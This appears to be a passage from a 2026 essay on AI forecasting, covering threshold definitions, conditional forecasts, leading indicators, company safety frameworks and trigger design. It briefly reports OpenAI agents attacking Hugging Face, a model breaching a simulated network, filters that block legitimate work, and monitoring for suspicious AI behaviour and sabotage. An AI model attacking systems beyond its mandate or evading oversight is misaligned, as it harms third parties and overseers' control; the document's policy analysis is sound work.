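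When a definition combines several tests, AI must pass all of them, so a single test that nobody has passed, or even tried, is enough to delay the forecast date. Metaculus's AGI question includes a demanding Turing test, academic and programming benchmarks, and assembling a model car. AI that could do all office work wouldn't count until it could also build the car. The site's "weakly general" question includes exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The community once expected such a system in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, but by early 2026 its estimate was April 2028.

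### Separate questions for ability and effect

Forecasters should ask a separate question about each threshold, worded so that people who disagree about AI would still agree on the answer. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, by a group of forecasters, discusses Matthew Barnett's question about when the world's energy use will first be 30% higher than in any earlier year. Anyone could check the answer in published statistics. But the update also notes that economic effects will probably lag behind the most dangerous abilities, so a question about energy can't replace one about what AI can do.

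Ability and effect need separate questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows. On average, its experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, which is roughly the standard for transformative AI. Their other answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because it mixes averages and medians, but the experts seem to think that AI could transform the world before it met the institute's definition of AGI. Using their AGI date as the date of transformation would miss that possibility.

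Forecasters could ask questions like these in each domain:

| Domain | Ability | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | When will AI alone do better than experts alone on a fixed set of research projects? | When will a named index of AI ability rise three times as fast as in 2024? |
| Economy | When will employers accept AI's work on 90% of a fixed sample of office tasks? | When will American output per hour rise by 5% in a year? |
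| Politics | When will armed robots hold a building without soldiers in an army's own trials? | When will a US law let a regulator block the release of a model? |
| Society | When will most people fail to tell an AI's voice from a friend's in a blind test? | When will a fifth of people call chatbots their main source of news? |

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but forecasters have to fix them in advance.

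### Conditional forecasts

Forecasts should include conditional probabilities, because separate dates don't show how the thresholds are linked. Suppose a forecaster gives automated research a 50% chance by 2028 and mass job losses a 50% chance by 2032. To show whether she thinks the first would lead to the second, she also has to estimate how likely the job losses would be by 2032 if AI automated research by 2028.

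If she answers 80%, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and the chance of at least one is 60%. If she answers 50%, she thinks the two are unrelated, and the chances are 25% and 75%. She would give the same separate dates in either case.

A conditional question can also show where two people disagree. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) differs from Lifland and colleagues mainly on what follows automated research. METR's findings are about how fast AI is taking over research, and they aren't evidence that AI able to do research would soon surpass experts at everything else. People who expect a long delay between the two think AI would first need data from outside AI research.

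Suppose both sides give automated research a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it does, one side sees a 70% chance of AI that surpasses experts at everything by the same date, and the other sees a 20% chance. Their overall forecasts for such AI are then 49%, near the middle of Lifland's range, and 14%. More evidence about research speed would do little to narrow that gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus already ask conditional questions. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, but 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Metaculus asks whether there will be a universal basic income five years after AGI, and in early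 2026 its forecasters gave this a 35% chance. They could answer without agreeing on when AGI would arrive.

A conditional forecast should define its condition as carefully as the event it predicts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest of the institute's scenarios for 2030 describes something close to AGI. If so, readers can learn little from the forecasts for "slow" progress about a world in which AI improves only modestly.

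Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because nobody can check one if its condition never comes true. They can mislead people about causes too. Governments might pause AI mainly after a serious accident, so catastrophe could be more likely in worlds with a pause even if pausing reduces the risk. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

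### Leading indicators

A leading indicator, a measure that changes before AI reaches a threshold, is most useful if forecasters decide beforehand what each result would mean. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, after several hypothetical test results. This committed them to an interpretation before they saw any real results.

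Without such a commitment, the interpretation can change along with the evidence. Kokotajlo's forecasts have relied on METR's 80% time horizons, meaning the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he lowered the horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. By August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Changing one's mind is reasonable, but a smooth curve of time horizons doesn't give a date by itself, because the date also depends on which horizon is required.

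METR's better-known horizon uses a 50% success rate and mostly covers tasks that suit AI. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) gives more reasons why this horizon may overstate AI's abilities. The people who set the human times were new to the code, and a regular employee might sometimes need only a tenth as long. At the 50% level, AI also fails about a third of the tasks every time, so more attempts wouldn't help with those.

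Data from real work suggest that the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those for research work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, horizons on real work would be only about 20 months behind those on benchmarks. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer.

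Staff surveys, such as the one behind Anthropic's twelvefold gain, have a similar problem. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the newest models rather than the older GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The companies and the comparisons differ, but asking what people would give up is probably the better method, because few people can judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

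Revenue is harder to exaggerate but easy to extrapolate too far. Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in the first half of 2026 that, by Wiblin's calculation, it would have equalled world GDP by early 2028 if that growth had continued. At the third quarter's slower growth, that wouldn't happen until about 2031. Neither date is a sensible forecast, and one quarter's results moved the projection by about three years.

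### Where forecasters went wrong

In October 2026, Todd scored about 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The errors differed a lot by subject:

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Competitive programming | Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
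| AI companies' sales | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI at work | Most forecasters: AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Forecasters badly underestimated AI's abilities, somewhat underestimated its sales and use at work, and were right about its effect on the whole economy. But "no large effect yet" is a safe prediction in most years, and some forecasters may have been right for the wrong reason. AI improved much faster than they expected and still had little effect on the economy. If they predicted little effect because they expected slow progress, they also overestimated how much faster progress would affect the economy. A forecast of GDP conditional on AI reaching 94% on FrontierMath would have revealed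 this second mistake.

Abilities were easier to predict one year ahead. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

Todd's scoring doesn't cover politics or social change, but *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) does, using Kokotajlo's forecasts. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into models that reason in writing and then into agents. He also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, but propaganda grew less than he had feared and the split didn't happen. Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world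 in 2026*, and thinks he was probably also wrong that AI would change people's political views.

*AI 2027* has a similar record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, later revised to about 75%. So the scenario's technical forecasts were right about the direction of progress but too fast. In the scenario, China also brings its AI companies' work under central control by mid-2026, but in reality those companies still compete with one another.

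These are mostly one person's forecasts, so they are weak evidence about forecasters in general. But Nardo's explanation is plausible. A forecaster can extend the trend in benchmark scores, but has no similar trend for predicting how voters will react to an accident or whether the US and China will negotiate. Forecasts of political and social thresholds should therefore have wider ranges than forecasts of technical ones.

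### One headline date

A single date is still useful because people can remember it, compare it with other people's and notice when it changes. Even a flawed survey question can show whether expectations are shifting, as long as its wording stays the same. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were 14 months apart, the date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Even if neither date is very reliable, researchers had clearly begun to expect faster progress.

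But a single date doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Ord's example is Kokotajlo's forecast, as of early 2026, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, four years away, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord thinks most people would take "four years" to mean roughly three to five.

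When a named year passes without the predicted event, people may dismiss the whole idea. Ord expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, because much of the press reported its illustrative scenario as a firm prediction. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in news articles about their later updates.

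Forecasts can also become outdated within months. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. In November, the group concluded from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by at least that much.

Forecasters who want a headline can at least include the event and the range, for example "AI better than the best human researchers: even odds by 2028, but a one in ten chance that it comes after 2045". They can then give separate dates for jobs, government and daily life. Newspapers might still shorten this to "2028", but anyone who looked up the forecast could see which event the date referred to.

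## How should people prepare if there are several thresholds?

Separate forecasts for technology, jobs, government and daily life are most useful to people who would act differently as each threshold approached. AI companies already plan this way for a few dangers. Their safety frameworks set capability levels in fields such as biology and AI research, and list the safeguards the companies will add when a model reaches each level.

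### Danger levels at AI companies

Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026. The version in force since July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. The company argues that if one careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it promises to delay if it has a very capable model, can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

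OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels", with alert levels below them to give early warning.

| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
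| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two levels: helping people with basic training, and replacing rare experts | High and Critical | One level |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | One level |
| AI research | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles in pace | High: like giving every researcher a strong engineering assistant. Critical: fully automated research | Two levels: much faster progress, and full automation |
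| AI working against people | One level, for AI trusted with sensitive systems | Under study, no set level | Two experimental levels |
| Manipulating people | None | None | One level |

Anthropic's models have cybersecurity safeguards, but no threshold in this policy requires them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 and left the problem to its other rules.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for AI research are far apart. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only that the pace of progress double. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and software that is three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into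 one, for a gain of 9², or 81, while five times the pace would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000. A company whose progress had tripled in speed would be well past Anthropic's threshold but could still be short of OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. About seven months later, it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level in any field. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

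OpenAI made this judgement itself. Outside confirmation came in December, when Astra had already been on sale for three months. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test was easier than a real attack, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model extra access, but the institute still thought the result supported the rating.

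OpenAI responded by isolating Astra more strictly, encrypting saved copies of it and monitoring its use of tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards can mistake legitimate work for an attack, and may then slow or stop tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI had also paused a large training run, which it restarted on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements.

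The pause is good evidence that a company will sometimes make a real sacrifice for safety. It is weaker evidence that the rating caused the response, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which already gave the company another reason to tighten security. That attack also came before OpenAI had rated any model as Critical, so a plan triggered by the rating would have started too late to prevent it.

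### Anthropic's research threshold

A threshold for AI research is harder to test. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for all its more capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, which is sensible now that the test is no longer conclusive.

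The rewrite came two weeks later, and the current policy has no entry-level threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but he wants them to honour it anyway. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

An outside review by METR concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic's models were doing too well on its best tests of research tasks for the results to be informative, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed a gap in its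 filters against chemical and biological misuse that it hadn't noticed for eleven months. A company can therefore recognise a threshold in time and still have less protection than it thinks.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's successive securities filings. In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. The November decision was based on what Anthropic expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

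A trigger based on expectations can come early enough to be useful. But Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision, and hasn't said which future models it has in mind.

Anthropic's plans for this threshold include logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI, and ambitious research on security. One part was ready early. By 6 October, Anthropic had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters and compared it with the combined efforts of its outside testers, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). A policy proposal on how fast AI development should go will come late. It is due by 15 January 2027, about two months after Anthropic declared that AI was accelerating its research past the threshold (EconoTimes,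 *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

### A trigger that comes too late

Suppose a government wants people to approve every major research decision at AI companies before AI speeds up progress fourfold, which it believes is the point of no return. Its plan has three parts:

- **Indicator:** auditors' estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress.
- **Trigger:** a twofold speed-up.
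- **Response:** a rule that requires human approval.

If AI reaches a twofold speed-up in January 2027, the change will take six months to show in the data, because enough new models must first appear. The auditors then need three months to report, and the rule takes effect six months later, in April 2028, for a total lag of 15 months.

Whether this is soon enough depends on how fast the speed-up is growing. If it doubles every 18 months, it reaches fourfold, the point of no return, in July 2028, and the rule arrives three months early. If it doubles every 12 months, the rule arrives three months late. If it doubles every six months, it reaches fourfold in July 2027, just as the auditors start work.

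The highest trigger that still leaves enough time is

danger level / 2^(lag / doubling time)

With a danger level of 4 and a lag of 15 months, the trigger has to be about 2.2 if the speed-up doubles every 18 months, about 1.7 if it doubles every 12 months, and 0.7 if it doubles every six months. A speed-up of 1 is the normal pace, so in the six-month case the government would have to act before there was any acceleration to measure.

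Lowering the trigger also causes more false alarms. An estimate as rough as METR's for Anthropic can't reliably distinguish 1.7 from 2. The government could instead shorten the lag by passing the rule in advance and keeping auditors permanently inside the companies. If that cut the lag to four months, a trigger of 2.5 would be early enough even with a doubling time of six months. The government could also attach light, reversible measures, such as weekly reporting, to a low trigger and keep more burdensome ones for a higher trigger.

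Auditors who measured only research speed would miss dangers that come from somewhere else, such as the damage to public debate in Kokotajlo's persuasion example. A government that expects several thresholds therefore needs indicators in several domains, and some safeguards that don't depend on any indicator.

### Triggers for jobs, politics and society

Few triggers exist outside technology, and the best examples concern unemployment. American states already extend unemployment benefits when joblessness passes set levels. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to everyone at the start of a recession. The payments would begin when the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year.

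Sahm designed her rule for recessions, which raise unemployment quickly, so it could miss slow job losses from AI. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points every month, it would never be more than 0.48 points above its lowest level in the previous year. After ten years, it would have risen from 4% to 8.8% without triggering any payments. A second trigger at a fixed level, such as 7%, would solve this problem. Neither trigger would count people who had stopped looking for work, so a government would also need to track the share of adults who have jobs.

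Of the three companies' thresholds, Google DeepMind's level for manipulation is the closest to a social one. It covers AI that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so it measures what a model can do rather than whether society has changed.

Political triggers seem rarer still. The bills before Congress would give regulators powers over dangerous models, but they aren't designed to respond to a shift in who holds power. A country's legislature could set such a trigger, for example by requiring its own approval for any further purchase of armed robots once a single office commanded 10% of the country's armed strength. It would have to pass this law early, while that office still depended on people who could refuse its orders.

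### The case for working on early changes

Forethought argues that many of the best opportunities may lie in the first large changes AI brings, even if later ones matter more. Its essay gives several reasons:

- People can predict early changes better, so they have a better idea of what would help.
- Only people alive before the first change can prepare for it, while others can work on the later ones when they are closer.
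- More people will probably pay attention to AI as time passes, so each person's work is likely to count for more now.
- AI may eventually do huge amounts of work on the later problems, which would make today's contribution to them small.
- Early changes affect how competently society deals with everything that follows.

If the economy changes first, for instance, Forethought suggests building technical and legal rules for AI agents of roughly human ability, and keeping power balanced between groups of people. A society that had learned to manage such agents might be richer, less corrupt and more willing to pay for safety, while one that hadn't might face mass unemployment, with small elites making the key decisions in secret. If AI first changes how people find information, the priority would be developing ways to measure which AI tools are trustworthy, so that people adopt those.

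Small changes usually precede large ones, and the earliest may not matter much. Preparation for some later problems must start now. The essay therefore doesn't conclude that everyone should work on whatever comes first.

The argument about AI doing the later work is the least secure. It assumes that AI will be good at safety research, and will do it honestly, before the later dangers arrive. So far, AI has been much better at work that a computer can check than at work that requires judgement, and much of safety research probably requires judgement.

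### Changing the order

People might also be able to change which threshold comes first. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion in a world much like today's would be unusually dangerous, because people would face superintelligence without the help that earlier AI could have given them. Funders could therefore speed up other uses of AI, such as tools that help large groups negotiate and reach agreements, or systems that make safety research easier to automate. They could pay for the technology, help people adopt it, or slow the adoption of more dangerous technology.

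Suppose automated research is four years away and good coordination tools are five. If funders cut the tools' development time by a third, the tools would arrive in about three years and four months, eight months before automated research. If automated research were only one year away, the same effort would leave the tools more than two years late. Speeding up the tools is therefore most useful when the two would otherwise arrive at around the same time. Forethought similarly recommends this when the dangerous path is fairly likely but not almost certain.

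One objection is that planners can't predict the order of the thresholds well enough to change it. Events in 2026 didn't quite follow the order of any of the three paths in Forethought's essay, and forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Another objection is that planners can't influence the order, because AI companies have far more money than the people who would pay for coordination tools, and they have strong reasons to automate their own research first. The tools might even make automated research arrive sooner, since a system that helps governments coordinate could also help a company manage thousands of AI researchers.

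These objections apply most to plans that work only if the predicted order is correct. A tool for checking compliance with agreements would be useful before an intelligence explosion and might still be useful during one. Planners who doubt their predictions could choose projects like this, and spend more on noticing mistakes and changing course. Slowing a technology requires more confidence, because if the planners are wrong about the order, people lose its benefits for nothing.

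### If an intelligence explosion comes first

The opposing view is that people should concentrate on superintelligence and leave other problems for later. If AI research accelerates before AI has changed much else, years of work on job losses or public debate could be wasted. If superintelligent AI is safe and does what people want, it could help to solve those problems; otherwise, they will hardly matter. Forethought agrees that in this scenario, preparing to automate safety research would be especially important and preparing for a coordinated slowdown might also be worthwhile.

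According to Forethought, the strongest case for this strategy depends on some combination of two beliefs. The first is that AI will improve so quickly or suddenly that earlier systems won't have time to change the world. The second is that people working on AI safety can do unusually well in this situation, because few others would be paying attention, the stakes would be extremely high and the world would still be familiar enough to plan for.

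The essay responds to the first belief by arguing that AI already seems close to causing important changes. On the second, it accepts that neglected work can have an outsized effect, but argues that other paths offer similar opportunities. It also questions whether the people concerned are well placed to help in a sudden explosion. It doesn't call their strategy clearly wrong, but suggests that the scenario gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world AI has already changed.

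Events in 2026 support both sides. AI became prominent in politics early, which suggests that the world won't be quite as unprepared as the sudden path assumes. But research has moved fast while the economy has moved slowly, which makes the first belief more plausible than it was when Forethought published the essay in December 2025.

The choice between working on superintelligence and working on early changes depends on how likely an intelligence explosion is to come first and how much good each kind of work would do. Suppose work on superintelligence is worth 10 if the explosion comes first and 4 if it doesn't, while work on early changes is worth nothing if the explosion comes first. If there is a 30% chance that it comes first, work on superintelligence has an expected value of 5.8. To match that, work on early changes would have to be worth about 8.3 if the explosion doesn't come first.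 If the chance is 60%, that work would have to be worth 19. People who agree about the odds can therefore still disagree about what to do if they expect different benefits from each kind of work.

### Short and long projects

Uncertainty about dates creates a similar choice between quick projects and slow ones. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people shouldn't pick whichever date suits them or wait until they know more. He compares picking a convenient date to a mayor hearing that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. People who wait will probably still be uncertain when the events begin, and by then only crude, hurried responses will be possible.

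He thinks governments and universities should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving soon, when the world would be least ready. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation.

His own example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Even a five-year project that lost half its expected value could be the best choice. In general,

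expected value = value if finished in time × (1 − chance of being too late)

A five-year project worth 10, with a 50% chance of being too late, has an expected value of 5, compared with 0.9 for a one-year project worth 1 with a 10% chance of being too late. Ord also favours quick projects to some extent because few people work on AI safety now, so direct work may achieve more today than it will later. This can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for all this.

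If there are several thresholds, different preparations have different deadlines. Research on how to align the first superhuman AI researcher is useful only if it is ready before that system exists. A plan for supporting people who lose their jobs could still be useful years after AI automates research, if automation takes that long to spread through the rest of the economy. Someone who expects one threshold to decide everything would give both projects the same deadline, and might give up on the job-loss plan too soon.

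Long projects also have to suit the world they finish in, which may be quite different from today's. Ord notes that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, there could be different governments, different leading companies and double-digit unemployment. He therefore advises people not to tailor long projects too closely to today's politics, and not to give up their principles to please whoever is in power now.

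Ord recommends that governments and the AI safety community make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date for transformative AI, while individuals specialise in what they do best. An engineer who can improve a company's security this year should probably do that, and a civil servant who could be running a ministry in ten years should probably stay in government. The same division of labour would work for the four domains, as long as somebody checks that all four are covered.
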